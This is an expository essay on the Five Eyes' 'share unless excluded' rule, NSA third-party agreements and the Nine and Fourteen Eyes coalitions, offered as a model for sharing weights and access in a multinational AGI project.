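# Graded intelligence sharing, from the Five Eyes to wider partnerships, as a model for a joint AGI project

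## Signals intelligence and the states that share it

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking states: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their agencies intercept communications and by default share most of what they collect with one another. The partnership grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War and rests on the UKUSA agreement of 1946, whose text the two governments kept secret for more than sixty years. Some thirty other states also exchange signals intelligence with the US National Security Agency (NSA), but each has its own agreement and receives less. Several of them meet in looser groups known as the Nine Eyes and the Fourteen Eyes. Access is therefore graded into circles of states that receive roughly the same amount, with inner circles receiving more than outer ones.

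### What the agencies collect

Signals intelligence comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals. NSA's *New UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a declassified file of British and American papers from the 1950s, gives the partners' own definition, which has two parts. Communications intelligence comes from messages sent by wire or radio by foreign governments, armed forces, parties and people acting for them, excluding the press and public broadcasts. Electronic intelligence comes from transmissions that are not messages, such as radar pulses. "Foreign" covers every country except the United States and the members of the Commonwealth, so it included France and West Germany as well as the Soviet Union.

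Suppose a listening station picks up an enciphered message from a foreign warship. The recording is raw intercept ("raw traffic" in the file), meaning signals that nobody has yet analysed. Some analysts then study who called whom, when, and how often. This is traffic analysis, and it can show that a fleet is moving even when nobody can read a word. Others try to break the cipher, which is called cryptanalysis. If they succeed, a translator puts the text into English and someone writes a report for ministers or commanders. That report is end product, which *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) defines as intelligence after analysis or interpretation. A report can also rest on traffic analysis alone, and the file lists "traffic intelligence" as a type of end product. The work also yields what the file calls technical material: knowledge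 of the cipher system, of the other side's radio procedures, and of the methods and equipment that the agency used to gain access.

An ally who receives the report learns a fact about the fleet. An ally who receives the raw intercept can search it for things that never interested the supplier, and also learns what the supplier can intercept. Technical material gives away the most, because the ally may then be able to intercept messages and break codes without help.

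### Members, parties and "Eyes"

Each of the five states has a signals agency in the partnership. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022) lists the agency's four counterparts as the NSA, Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Canada's Communications Security Establishment and New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau. The wider groups add European states.

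| Group | Members | Evidence for the membership |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Declassified agreement and official statements |
| Nine Eyes | The Five Eyes with Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway | Leaked documents only |
| Fourteen Eyes | The Nine Eyes with Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden | Leaked NSA documents, with a list as of April 2013 |

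"Fourteen Eyes" is the NSA's informal name for SIGINT Seniors Europe, a coalition of agencies that holds a yearly conference. The member list comes from the internal NSA newsletters on which The Intercept based *The Powerful Global Spy Alliance You Never Knew Existed*. The Nine Eyes is less clearly defined. The Seniors started in 1982 with nine members, but The Intercept's account does not link them to the Nine Eyes. The groups also nest less neatly than their names suggest. A Pacific branch of the Seniors began with the Five Eyes, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand, and by 2013 it had added India, as well as France, which already belonged to the European branch.

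The agencies themselves usually talk of parties. For the United States, a second party is any of the other four Five Eyes members. The NSA uses the phrase in public, for instance in *UKUSA Agreement Release*, its web page of declassified papers. A third party is now a lesser partner, a state outside the five whose agency has a bilateral signals intelligence deal with the NSA. The term used to be broader. In the papers of 1956 it covered every person or authority outside the United States and the Commonwealth, whether or not they cooperated, so it included enemies.

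The word "Eyes" comes from markings on documents. British and Canadian papers may carry the words "Eyes Only" after the names of the countries whose officials can read them. Cryptosmith's *"Eyes Only" Security Marking*, a post on a computer security blog, gives the example of "UK Eyes Only", which keeps a paper inside Britain. The marking for all five states was "AUS/CAN/NZ/UK/US EYES ONLY", which was shortened to "Five Eyes" and is written as FVEY. Such a marking is a caveat, which limits the countries that may have a paper. It is separate from the classification level, such as "top secret", which sets how closely the paper must be guarded. A former signals analyst, writing on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, recalled usually seeing FVEY, and almost never the long form, between 1976 and 1982. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that the name began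 as office shorthand well before the public heard it.

### Origins

American codebreakers visited Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in February 1941, ten months before the United States entered the war (BBC, *Diary reveals birth of secret UK-US spy pact*). Written agreements followed in 1943. In September 1945 President Truman authorised the US Army and Navy to continue the collaboration (Kim and Perlin), and on 5 March 1946 the two sides signed the British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement (BRUSA, later UKUSA), under which each would give the other everything it did not specifically exclude. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not parties to the agreement, but under the papers of the mid-1950s they "will not be regarded as Third Parties" either. Britain sponsored their entry, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. They received technical material only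 where the director of the NSA or of GCHQ judged it relevant to their tasks. Canada ran its own centre in Ottawa, while the one in Melbourne was a joint British, Australian and New Zealand body that took technical direction from GCHQ. What people now call the inner circle therefore had its own grades of access and independence when it formed.

### How any of this is known

For decades, the governments in the agreement told even their own leaders little about it. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, no Australian prime minister saw the agreement until Gough Whitlam insisted on it in 1973. David Lange, New Zealand's prime minister in the 1980s, wrote that he learned from a journalist's book how far the country had committed itself to an international electronic network. Sources differ on when the secrecy ended. The Australian agency says the agreement stayed hidden from the public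 until 2005, Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* reports that GCHQ first acknowledged it in 2006, and Open Rights Group's *Global surveillance* (2020) dates official acknowledgement to 2010.

The firmest evidence is also the oldest. NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) announced that the NSA and GCHQ had jointly released papers covering 1940 to 1956 in June 2010. The 1946 agreement is now public as The National Archives' *British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1946). The NSA has since added a few later items, including an appendix from February 1961 listed on a further page of NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. These are the partners' own working texts, so they are hard to dispute, but they need careful reading. The text that writers usually quote as the 1955 agreement is a redraft that GCHQ circulated in October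 1956. Representatives of the two agencies had agreed it informally, but their governing boards had not yet approved it. Censors have also cut the papers heavily, leaving little more than the title of the appendix on moving the agencies in an emergency.

In July 2017 the campaign group Privacy International and a legal clinic at Yale Law School sued the NSA and three other US government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request official records. Kim and Perlin, who both came from the organisations that sued, reviewed the more recent documents that the lawsuit produced. These include a 1985 NSA review that found the 1946 principles intact, so the 1956 redraft is a better guide than its unfinished status would suggest. The latest is an NSA policy, revised in November 2016, on how the other four members may use its classified computer systems.

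Some of the gaps in these records result from poor record-keeping rather than secrecy, and the full terms of the Five Eyes may never have been written down. In a 1993 memorandum, the NSA acknowledged that no single document was detailed enough to serve as the agreement with Britain, and that listing everything the two sides shared would take too many working hours. Much of the division of labour had developed informally between people who knew each other. The government also could not find most of the many side agreements sought in the lawsuit.

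Most of what the public knows about third parties and the outer groups comes from a large collection of NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, passed to journalists in 2013. Open Rights Group notes that many of them bear the FVEY mark, which means the NSA was willing to let its four closest partners read them. The documents are more candid than official releases, but they give one agency's view of its partners, often in a chatty staff newsletter, and they stop in 2013. The Intercept could say only that the European and Pacific groups were probably still active, and both the NSA and GCHQ declined to answer its questions.

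Official statements since then confirm the basic arrangement but reveal little else. In February 2026 a defence minister, asked which agreements govern NSA staff in Britain, replied that the relationship rests primarily on UKUSA and the Five Eyes partnership, and that any details about US intelligence personnel are classified (Parallel Parliament, *US National Security Agency*, 2026). The CIA's *Ask Molly*, a column that answers questions from the public, says the five now share all types of intelligence, not just intercepts. It dates the entry of Canada, Australia and New Zealand to 1955, whereas the NSA gives 1948 for Canada and 1956 for the other two. There was probably no single moment of joining. All three already had arrangements with London by the mid-1950s, and the date depends on which document one counts.

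Less evidence is available about the outer groups than about the Five Eyes. The Five Eyes documents include the agreement itself, several of its appendices and a handful of internal policies, though most of this material is more than ten years old. For the Fourteen Eyes there are newsletters and a list of members, and for the Nine Eyes little more than a name and a membership. Popular accounts rarely mention this difference. Many come from companies that sell privacy software, which have a commercial reason to make the outer groups sound formal and all-seeing, and they describe those groups with more confidence than the documents justify. Accounts without that commercial motive also contain errors. TheCollector's *How the Five Eyes Alliance Quietly Shaped Modern Geopolitics* describes Norway, Denmark and West Germany as "signing on" to UKUSA in the 1950s. But the agreement had only two parties,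 and it barred each from revealing its existence to a third party unless both agreed. Those three states probably made separate deals in those years, without joining UKUSA.

### Why compare this with AI

The comparison requires three terms from AI. Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Query access is permission to send a model inputs and receive its outputs while someone else keeps the weights. A joint artificial general intelligence (AGI) project is a proposed programme in which several states together build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Its members would face a problem that Britain and the United States have been handling since 1946. They would hold secrets that are valuable partly because other states lack them. Some members would contribute far more money, computing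 power and expertise than others, and would expect to receive more in return. Yet the strongest members would still want something from the rest, and would have to share enough to keep them in the project without losing control of what they shared.

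## The Five Eyes rule: share unless excluded

Under the British-US agreement of March 1946, each side by default gives the other whatever it gets from foreign communications, and has to take a specific step to withhold anything. It is harder to withhold a product, such as a decrypted message, than a method, such as the technique that broke the cipher.

The wording hardly changed in the agreement's first ten years. American and British officials approved a draft on 1 November 1945, released by the NSA as *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945). Its main clauses reappear in the October 1956 redraft in the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955). According to Kim and Perlin, a 1985 NSA review found that only a few proper nouns in the original had changed.

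### What each side owes the other

The agreement lists six operations and obliges each party to hand over the products of all of them. If the target were a foreign warship that sends enciphered messages, the products might look like this:

| Operation in the agreement | Possible product |
|---|---|
| Collecting traffic | The recorded signal, still in cipher |
| Acquiring communications documents and equipment | A codebook or cipher machine from the ship |
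| Traffic analysis | A chart of which stations call the ship, and when |
| Cryptanalysis | The recovered code or cipher |
| Decryption and translation | The text of the message in English |
| Acquiring information on communications organisation, practices, procedures and equipment | A description of how that navy runs its radio network |

The exchange is unrestricted on all work that either side undertakes, unless one party asks to exclude something and the other agrees. Both declared they would keep such exclusions to "the absolute minimum". They also undertook to apply no restrictions beyond those they had reported and agreed, so an exclusion that one side kept secret would break the agreement.

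A separate clause covers methods and techniques. Exchange is again the norm, but a party may withhold a method when its "special interests" require it, and the other party has no veto. The withholding party must notify its partner and describe the method in enough detail to convey its significance. It decides for itself how much detail is enough, so the description can be very thin, but the partner still learns that something is being withheld.

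An appendix turned these clauses into a routine in which each side supplies raw intercept, end product and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request", along with information about its priorities and facilities, including planned ones. NSA's *Tabular comparison* shows that the same phrase appeared in an earlier set of appendices to the 1946 agreement. Sharing without request matters because an ally that has to ask can only ask for material it already suspects the other side has.

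In the main agreement, the duty to share covers only communications intelligence. The agencies exchange other material when it helps the technical work and does not harm national interests. One agency may give, lend, sell or rent equipment to the other, and the recipient may owe royalties on it even if the supplier pays none.

### The dispute over exceptions

The British and Americans argued about exceptions when they met in Washington in the autumn of 1945. NSA's *Minutes of the Joint Meeting of Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board* (1945) records their last discussion of the issue. Sir Edward Travis, who headed Britain's codebreaking organisation, had authority from London to arrange 100 per cent collaboration. He argued that any exception would lead to suspicion between the partners and make the work less efficient. Rear Admiral Joseph Redman, who chaired the meeting, did not think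 the British could expect complete exchange in every operation. The US Navy was willing to share the codes and ciphers it recovered, but it wanted to keep control of its methods, especially those from work outside current production. Travis gave way, subject to London's approval.

General W. Preston Corderman of the US Army wanted to loosen the products clause as well. He suggested that notifying the other side of an exclusion should be enough, since the partners might not always agree on one. Colonel Thomas Ervin preferred to require agreement because it would push the two sides to settle their differences, and the meeting kept that wording.

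Corderman also noticed a problem that the meeting never really solved. The text separates the products of cryptanalysis from its methods, but a codebreaker who solves a cipher usually obtains both. Corderman expected technicians to regard methods as at least a by-product of the work, and to be unsure which clause applied. The Navy proposed defining the product narrowly, as recovered codes and ciphers. Everyone eventually accepted the British view that the text needed no definition, since a party could always withhold a method under the methods clause. The people doing the work were therefore left to decide where the boundary between the two clauses lay.

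The duty to notify and describe was added very late. All three versions under discussion, dated 31 October, let a party withhold methods without telling the other. According to the minutes, the meeting approved that clause as written. But the clean copy dated 1 November, which the secretaries circulated as the approved text, contains the duty. The minutes do not record who added it or why. The duty partly addresses Travis's worry about suspicion, because a partner who is told of each omission has less reason to imagine others.

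### Outsiders and the Commonwealth

A partner who receives nearly everything could pass it on or trade it. The agreement therefore bars each party from dealing with outsiders on communications intelligence until both parties agree that the deal is advisable. The party making the deal can then carry it out as it sees fit and need not reveal its channels, but it must make the results available to its partner. The NSA's 1985 review described the arrangement in much the same terms, so it had lasted four decades, and the agency's separate deals with third parties developed under it.

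Under another clause, neither side could approach an agency in the other's government except through that government's signals intelligence board or with the board's approval. A further clause required each side to get the other's consent, case by case, before giving intelligence to anyone, official or private, who would exploit it commercially.

Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not fit this scheme. They had not signed, but Britain already worked with them and did not want Washington to treat them as outsiders. Delegates at the 1945 meeting considered letting the United States deal with any dominion after only hearing London's views. The British wanted a right of approval, although F. H. Hinsley, one of their delegates, conceded that London could not claim complete authority over the dominions' agencies. The Americans agreed to seek London's approval before dealing with any dominion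 except Canada, for which they had only to hear London's views first. Corderman worried that Canada could play the two powers off against each other if either could approve what it received.

Appendix J of the 1955 version set out the terms for Commonwealth countries, which were neither parties nor third parties. Only Canada, Australia and New Zealand then counted as collaborating countries. Britain had obtained formal assurances from all three that they would obey the relevant clauses. They also had to accept the joint security regulations "unequivocally", and their access depended on continuing to follow them.

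In return, the three countries received far more than an outsider could expect, though on weaker terms than Britain's. In the clearest case, the joint centre in Melbourne exchanged raw intercept, technical material and end product directly with the NSA, but only on tasks that the NSA placed within the field of collaboration. GCHQ had to tell the NSA before the centre took on any new task. Exchanges were to be "complete in scope", but in special circumstances each agency could withhold material at its own discretion, and the appendix does not require it to notify the other or seek its consent. Neither Britain nor the United States could pass the other's intelligence to the three countries without permission, unless the two had agreed otherwise.

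The rule "share unless excluded" applied in full only between the two founders. The other three members had a version that depended partly on decisions made in London and Washington.

### How the rule worked in practice

Britain and the United States had to avoid duplicating work without either losing access to the results. Under an appendix revised in 1955, they would exchange proposals for eliminating duplication, and both would still receive all the raw intercept unless one agreed to do without it. A partner could then leave a target largely to the other and still check its analysis. The partners considered it undesirable and impracticable, as a general principle, to make each side solely responsible for certain major tasks.

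Thirty years later, according to the 1985 review, the NSA and GCHQ agreed on collection, processing and reporting for each target of mutual interest. Each agency had analysts in the other's headquarters, and the two ran some operations jointly. Staff at every level visited one another, and senior managers met at yearly conferences. GCHQ also had direct access to NSA computer systems, so it could get some material without anyone at the NSA deciding to send it. The review found a heavy flow of raw intercept, technical results and finished intelligence between the agencies.

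An NSA background paper written for President Clinton in May 1997, before a meeting with Tony Blair, again called the exchange "unrestricted", except for areas that either party specifically excluded, such as "U.S. ONLY" information. The paper also says that some part of GCHQ, redacted in the text, existed solely to carry out tasks for the NSA.

The NSA's later descriptions of exclusion are looser than the original clause. In 1946 a party needed its partner's agreement to exclude a product, but the 1985 and 1997 papers mention only a request by either party. This may be shorthand, or the NSA may have come to think that asking was enough. The censors cut the next passage of the 1997 paper, which might have settled the point. An NSA directive of 2012 describes narrower sharing. The other four members receive raw intercept, technical material and reports from American work "on mutual targets",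 along with intelligence that bears on their own interests, which is still a great deal but not everything the United States collects.

The agencies had also lost track of the exchange. In 1993 and 1994 congressional, Defense Department and government audit staff were looking into foreign exchanges, and the NSA began its own review of what it exchanged with Britain. A full list would have taken too many working hours, so the agency's Operations Directorate proposed that managers list three other things instead:

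- what the NSA did not exchange with Britain, to the best of the managers' knowledge;
- what it might have to change or stop sharing within the next five to eight years;
- what new material it ought to share.

When sharing is the default, counting the exceptions makes sense because there should be fewer of them. But the 1946 text allowed no exclusion of a product unless the two sides had reported and agreed it. If officials had followed that rule closely, the NSA should already have had a register of exclusions. It had to ask managers what they knew, which suggests that it had no complete register. The action memorandum of January 1994 went further and attached a template for listing exactly what the NSA exchanged, by country and topic. Kim and Perlin do not report whether anyone ever completed it.

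### Placed staff and shared databases

It is much harder to keep excluded information from a partner's officer who works in the same building than to mark a document as excluded and keep it in a safe. Under the 1956 redraft, liaison officers normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the partner's agency that produced communications intelligence, except for those that held "unexchangeable" information. The two directors could also agree to assign specialists to each other's units.

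A liaison officer openly represents the home agency, while someone on placement, whom the NSA calls an "integree", is supposed to work solely under the direction of the host. A 2014 NSA policy states this for staff from the other four members. In an earlier, undated assessment of the relationship with Britain, an NSA liaison officer complained that the distinction between the two roles was breaking down. The officer wrote that GCHQ had begun to use some of its integrees as representatives, and that others had become special assistants, sometimes in units with sensitive missions, where they acted as "lobbyists for GCHQ seniors in policy matters".

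The officer gave two examples. In the first, a GCHQ official had lobbied hard to place someone in a particular post at the NSA. The NSA refused because GCHQ would have learned about sensitive operations that the two agencies did not share. In the second, a well-placed person from GCHQ had drafted a memorandum that committed the NSA to helping GCHQ. The officer did not say whether the help was justified, but called the propriety of the situation "disturbing". Because much of the relationship rested on such memoranda, whoever drafted one could change the partners' obligations to each other.

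The officer's wider complaint was that people at many levels of the NSA made separate decisions about exchanging staff and connecting computers, with nobody in overall control. The officer asked whether a charter should limit the work that integrees could do, and whether the number of electronic links should depend on the NSA's design or GCHQ's needs. The assessment is one official's view, much of its text is missing, and it contains no evidence that GCHQ learned anything it should not have. But it shows how an exclusion can fail even if nobody hands over an excluded document.

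The NSA later adopted a firmer control for databases. Its directive, last revised in September 2015, lets staff from another Five Eyes member use a database or data set only if everything classified in it is already marked releasable to that partner, or if the system can restrict them to the records that are. Users working from their own agency must register, and the directive provides for training and audits. Integrees inside an American unit must list the databases they have used. A separate policy, as revised in 2016, bars partners from having cryptographic keys reserved for the United States or material that protects nuclear command and control.

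In effect, the directive reverses the default for individual records. Under the agreement, material is shared unless someone excludes it, but a database user sees a record only if someone has marked it releasable. The two rules give the same result as long as officials mark nearly everything for release. If officials forget or are too cautious, the partner loses material that nobody formally withheld and receives no notice of the loss.

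Kim and Perlin also point out that, under the directive's definition, a data set can hold material that nobody has yet assessed for intelligence value or edited to hide the identities of Americans. It is unclear how the NSA can decide what it can release to a partner before anyone has examined the material.

### Whether the members spy on one another

The declassified Five Eyes agreement contains no promise by the parties not to spy on one another, though politicians and journalists often describe the Five Eyes as a pact against mutual spying. When the papers came out in 2010, the AP news agency called the agreement a secret deal not to spy on one another. A legal scholar writing for Lawfare, a website on national security law, searched the text for this "no spy" language and found none. The nearest thing is the definition of foreign communications, which leaves out those of the United States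 and the Commonwealth. This frees each party from any duty to exchange what it collects about the other, but does not forbid it from collecting.

When asked in February 2014 whether France might receive the same no-spy agreement as Britain, President Obama said the United States had no such agreement with any country, CBS News reported.

The two governments do seem to have an informal understanding about targeting each other's citizens. The most detailed account is in NSA's *Collection, Processing and Dissemination of Allied Communications* (2013), a leaked extract from a draft directive that the Snowden Archive, a university catalogue of the leaked papers, dates to 2005. According to the draft, the 1946 agreement had "evolved to include a common understanding" that the two governments would not target each other's citizens, but each had reserved the right to do so alone when its national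 interest required it.

Under the draft, the NSA could target people or communications systems in another Five Eyes country with that country's full knowledge and cooperation. It could also act without telling the partner if disclosure would harm American interests, or go ahead after the partner had declined a proposal to work together. In those cases the NSA's head of signals intelligence had to approve the operation, and everything it produced had to stay in channels closed to foreigners. The draft's markings let all five countries read the paragraph on joint targeting but restrict the paragraph on acting alone to Americans.

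This is a draft. The South China Morning Post's *Secret document suggests US spies could eavesdrop top allies citizens* reports that the NSA did not answer when reporters asked whether it had become policy, or whether the agency had ever spied on Britain without consent. A May 2007 memo that leaked with the draft describes a policy that was in force. The NSA and the British liaison office in Washington had agreed that American analysts could use British email addresses, internet addresses, and fax and mobile numbers that they had picked up while pursuing other targets. A 2004 rule had covered only phone numbers. Analysts could use these details to trace who was in contact with whom, but could not deliberately collect the content of British messages without further authority. So even with British consent, an arrangement between officials could reduce the protection for British citizens.

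Canadian sources describe a similar understanding. A Canadian signals intelligence official told Parliament that the partners have "conventions" against targeting each other's citizens, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. *Highlights of Reports Submitted to the Minister in 2015–2016*, by OCSEC, the watchdog over Canada's signals agency, says that the partners commit themselves to respecting the privacy of each other's citizens. It adds that each partner serves a sovereign state, which may depart from that commitment in exceptional circumstances if it judges this necessary for its national interests. OCSEC's *Highlights of Reports Submitted to the Minister in 2016–2017* gives the example of Canadians abroad whom a partner knows to be engaged in terrorism or supporting it. The Canadian account matches the American draft on the main point, so the reserved right was probably more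 than a passing idea at the NSA. The understanding restrains everyday collection, but each state decides for itself when an exception is justified.

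## Third parties and the Nine and Fourteen Eyes

Unlike a Five Eyes member, a third party receives nothing by default, and what it does receive depends on its own agreement with the NSA. Charlie Meals, then the NSA's deputy director for signals intelligence, explained in *Chef's Choice*, a column for NSA staff, that the agency does not share information "across the board" with third-party states (Meals, 2003). It draws up agreements for particular missions and shares only specified types of information and capability. Meals wanted the agency to use such agreements more.

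### How a state becomes a third party

An intelligence agency becomes a third party by signing a formal agreement with the NSA, and the two then record the details of their cooperation in memoranda of understanding. The scope of cooperation differs by country and changes over time, according to *NSA's Strategic Mission List* (2014), a page on the intelligence blog Electrospaces. Its list for 2013, based on the Snowden documents, has 33 third parties. Many are NATO members or other close allies such as Japan, but the list also includes Algeria, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Meals had encouraged staff to consider countries that were not close allies, and to approach a country's armed forces if the NSA could not deal with its civilian authorities. Third-party status therefore means that two agencies have something to trade, but it reveals little about how far their governments trust each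 other.

Some of the cooperation is very specific. In a programme called CROSSHAIR, antennas around the world take bearings on a radio signal so that analysts can locate the transmitter. Sixteen third parties took part, including Ethiopia, Taiwan, and both India and Pakistan, but not France or Germany.

Second and third parties can both receive raw intercept as well as finished reports, but on different terms. GCHQ, a second party, can expect raw intercept on any target of mutual interest unless the NSA has excluded it. Third parties such as the Danish and Thai agencies can expect it only where an agreement provides for it.

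The agreement also gives a third party no general protection from NSA collection. The Five Eyes have at least an informal understanding not to spy on each other's citizens, with exceptions, but the NSA and its third parties spy on one another. Some programmes include a narrower promise. Under RAMPART-A, partner states host American equipment and give the NSA access to international cables. The NSA promised not to use that access to collect data on the host country's citizens, but it allowed unspecified exceptions and promised nothing about its other sources.

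### Third-party staff in NSA buildings

By 2006, officers from the other four Five Eyes agencies, known as second parties, had long worked inside the NSA. But no third party had ever placed an employee in an NSA workspace, either at Fort Meade or in the field. That July, two NSA offices told staff in *Up For Consideration* (2006) that the agency would now consider allowing this. They credited much of the success of the second-party relationships to having people in each other's buildings, and wrote that third parties were in many cases supplying intelligence the agency could not replace.

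Accommodating its four Five Eyes partners had made it harder for the NSA to work with other American agencies. Its main classified network, NSANet, ran at the Five Eyes level, so second-party staff could work on it, but the network that the rest of American intelligence used was closed to all foreigners. A Norwegian or German officer would presumably have needed yet another arrangement, since NSANet was open only to the Five Eyes.

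The new policy let any NSA signals intelligence unit propose a third-party placement, which managers would weigh on mission need, cost and benefit. A few years later, analysts from nine countries, four of them third parties, worked together in an operations centre at Bagram airfield in Afghanistan. Setting up a shared workplace for one war was probably easier than admitting a third party to a headquarters that handled everything.

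### The Seniors in Europe and the Pacific

Under bilateral agreements, Norway and Spain can each share intelligence with the NSA without sharing anything with each other. SIGINT Seniors Europe, the Fourteen Eyes, was an answer to this limitation. When it first met in 1982, its members exchanged information about the Soviet Union's military. The director of the NSA chairs it, and an executive board runs it day to day. NSA's *SIGINT Partnership Agrees to Greater Sharing* (2010) lists four bodies that worked under the board on terrorism, the shared computer network, tools and techniques, and roadside bombs in Afghanistan.

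A senior NSA official once called the group a "waste of good food", according to NSA's *SIGINT Seniors Making History* (2005). It became more active after the September 2001 attacks. Its members formed a counterterrorism coalition that December, and in 2004 they provided round-the-clock warning of threats to the Athens Olympics, the first time they had done this for any event. By their 2005 conference they were sharing metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, and acknowledged that this involved their more sensitive sources and methods. The group had twelve members in 2005 and fourteen by 2010.

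Continental European agencies remained third parties after joining the Fourteen Eyes. A footnote in an NSA document, hosted by the digital rights group EFF (2014), lists all fourteen members and describes the nine continental ones as third parties. Decisions by the agency heads also did not automatically widen anyone's access. At their Berlin conference in June 2010, they agreed in principle to share more about Afghanistan, terrorism, piracy and the defence of computer networks. The NSA then reminded its staff that turning this into policy was "not automatic", and that its existing rules on foreign sharing generally covered such exchanges.

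The NSA's director proposed the Pacific group in 2004, and the other founding members announced in January 2005 that they would join, according to NSA's *Linguistic Resource Sharing in Asia Pacific Takes Step Forward* (2007). At first the group covered only terrorism. NSA's *SIGINT Seniors Pacific Successes Highlighted at Conference* (2007) reports that members issued 70 intelligence reports in about a year, half of them from the NSA. Members also identified 20 terrorist groups of strategic interest and compiled detailed summaries on six of them.

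New members could join the Pacific group only if the agency heads agreed by consensus. This gave Singapore, South Korea and Thailand a say in whom the Americans admitted, which they lacked in the NSA's bilateral deals. Japan turned down an invitation when the group formed. India accepted one in 2008, after the NSA's director travelled to New Delhi with a delegation that included representatives from Singapore and New Zealand.

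### What the networks carried

Each group had its own computer network, and the networks set practical limits on what members could see.

| Network | Users | What it carried |
|---|---|---|
| SIGDASYS, in operation from 1986 | Agencies in Seniors Europe | Military signals intelligence and copies of intercepts; after 2001 also contact diagrams, voice clips and texts for translation |
| CENTER ICE, due for deployment in late 2005 | Field units of Seniors Europe members in Afghanistan | Tactical intelligence about the war, including threats |
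| CRUSHED ICE, launched in November 2006 | Agencies in Seniors Pacific | Counterterrorism intelligence up to the "secret" level, as reports, voice, email, files and maps |

The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposed SIGDASYS to get signals intelligence to NATO commanders at the front. It also served as a back-up in case a member lost its capacity to collect, according to *Maximator and other European SIGINT alliances* (2020), a post on the Electrospaces blog. It later became a shared database where members deposited material and received material in return, which reduced the large overlap in what they collected. The system played an important part in the Gulf War of 1990–91.

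The other two networks were American. The NSA paid for and built CENTER ICE, which linked units in the field through a central hub. In 2005 nine of the twelve European Seniors members committed to the first phase. Belgium, Denmark and Sweden wanted to take part but did not yet have firm plans to send troops. The NSA then used the same technology for CRUSHED ICE, which ran between national headquarters. In June 2007 the NSA's office in Hawaii used CRUSHED ICE to send a recording that every Pacific member could open, the group's first such exchange. Members had already listed the Asian and Pacific languages they could help with and those they wanted help with, so an agency could now send a recording to a partner whose linguists understood it.

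An agency connected to CRUSHED ICE could therefore see only counterterrorism material that someone had chosen to put there, classified no higher than "secret". It could not reach the NSA's other holdings through the network.

### The plan for a permanent site

In 2013 the NSA wanted to put analysts from the European Seniors in one permanent building. GCHQ was "all in", according to documents The Intercept published, but some members, unnamed in the documents, kept resisting.

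The NSA preferred Britain as the host because this would give it the most flexibility in "tuning the operation to benefit the Five Eyes". It also considered France, but expected some European governments to be wary of hosting the site, partly because of human rights law. In the same year it proposed moving the group's exchanges from SIGDASYS, which it described as dated and limited "but sovereign", to a more advanced system hosted by the United States.

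The reasons for the resistance are unknown, but one may be the terms of the two proposals. Members that used SIGDASYS shared through a system that the group owned. Under the new plans, they would have worked on an American system and perhaps in a British building, both designed by agencies that shared far more with each other than with them. A member could reasonably have wanted the joint analysis but objected to those terms.

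### What the Nine Eyes was

The public first heard of the Nine Eyes in November 2013. Many accounts since have treated it as a permanent tier between the Five Eyes and the Fourteen Eyes. The Daily Dot, a news site, presented it as the next group after the Five Eyes but added that the reports did not make clear how the two groups' access differed.

The Nine Eyes were probably not the nine founders of Seniors Europe, though the NSA's short history of the Seniors does not name the founders. Australia and New Zealand belong to the Nine Eyes but were still not in Seniors Europe in 2005. Germany is not one of the Nine Eyes but may have been a founder, since it proposed the Seniors' own network, which was running four years after the group first met.

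The better candidate for the Nine Eyes is the Afghanistan SIGINT Coalition, an American-led group of agencies heavily involved in the war, described in NSA's *New Policy for the Coalition in Afghanistan Is Signed* (2011). Its first nine members were the Nine Eyes states. The coalition began in 2009, and *Maximator and other European SIGINT alliances* states that it was initially known as the 9-Eyes. Germany and Sweden joined in 2010, and Belgium, Italy and Spain had joined by January 2013. When the public learned of the Nine Eyes, the coalition already had fourteen members, the same fourteen as Seniors Europe. It seems to have dissolved by the end of 2014. Since 2022 the NSA's website has acknowledged that as many as 14 nations worked together on signals intelligence in Iraq and Afghanistan.

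The name "9-Eyes" is weak evidence of a standing tier, because from 2008 people also used it for a somewhat different set of countries on a military research network.

While it lasted, the coalition was closer than the Seniors. Its members fed phone metadata directly into the Real Time Regional Gateway, the NSA's analysis system for the war, and could use the system's data in real time. The Intercept (2019) reports that intelligence from the system contributed to more than 70 per cent of combat operations in Afghanistan in 2011.

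Germany was reportedly annoyed at being left out of the Nine Eyes, though it had to wait only about a year. It already belonged to Seniors Europe and had committed to CENTER ICE in 2005, so any annoyance suggests that the new coalition offered something the older arrangements did not. Denmark had not been ready to commit to CENTER ICE in 2005 but was a founding member of the Nine Eyes, so the order in which states gained access changed within a few years, even for the same war.

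### Close on one subject, distant on another

The groups are not nested rings, because an outer group can leave out members of an inner one, and a state's closeness to the centre can vary by subject. Australia and New Zealand joined Seniors Europe only after its 2005 conference, and stayed outside its counterterrorism coalition. The Five Eyes itself does not always act as a single group. The NSA's list of priorities for January 2007 was marked for release to Australia, Britain and Canada but not to New Zealand, and the five have formed smaller groups of three and four for military operations that not all of them joined.

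France is an example of a state whose position depends on the subject. It was among the first nine in the Afghan coalition and belonged to both the European and Pacific Seniors. But an undated NSA paper on computer network operations, which include breaking into foreign systems, puts France in a third tier of "limited" cooperation, alongside India, Israel and Pakistan. The second tier has 19 mostly European countries, including Iceland, Luxembourg and Switzerland, which were not third parties in 2013. A popular book on the Snowden documents treated this second tier as a list of the third parties, which helped spread the idea of a single ranking.

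France also has an agreement with the Five Eyes, code-named LUSTRE, which became known through the Snowden documents in 2013. It covers cooperation in signals intelligence and the exchange of data with the DGSE, the French foreign intelligence service. The DGSE began discussing closer cooperation with the NSA and GCHQ in November 2006 and signed a memorandum on data exchange with the NSA in 2011. LUSTRE's terms are secret, so it is hard to tell how far it raised France's status above that of other third parties.

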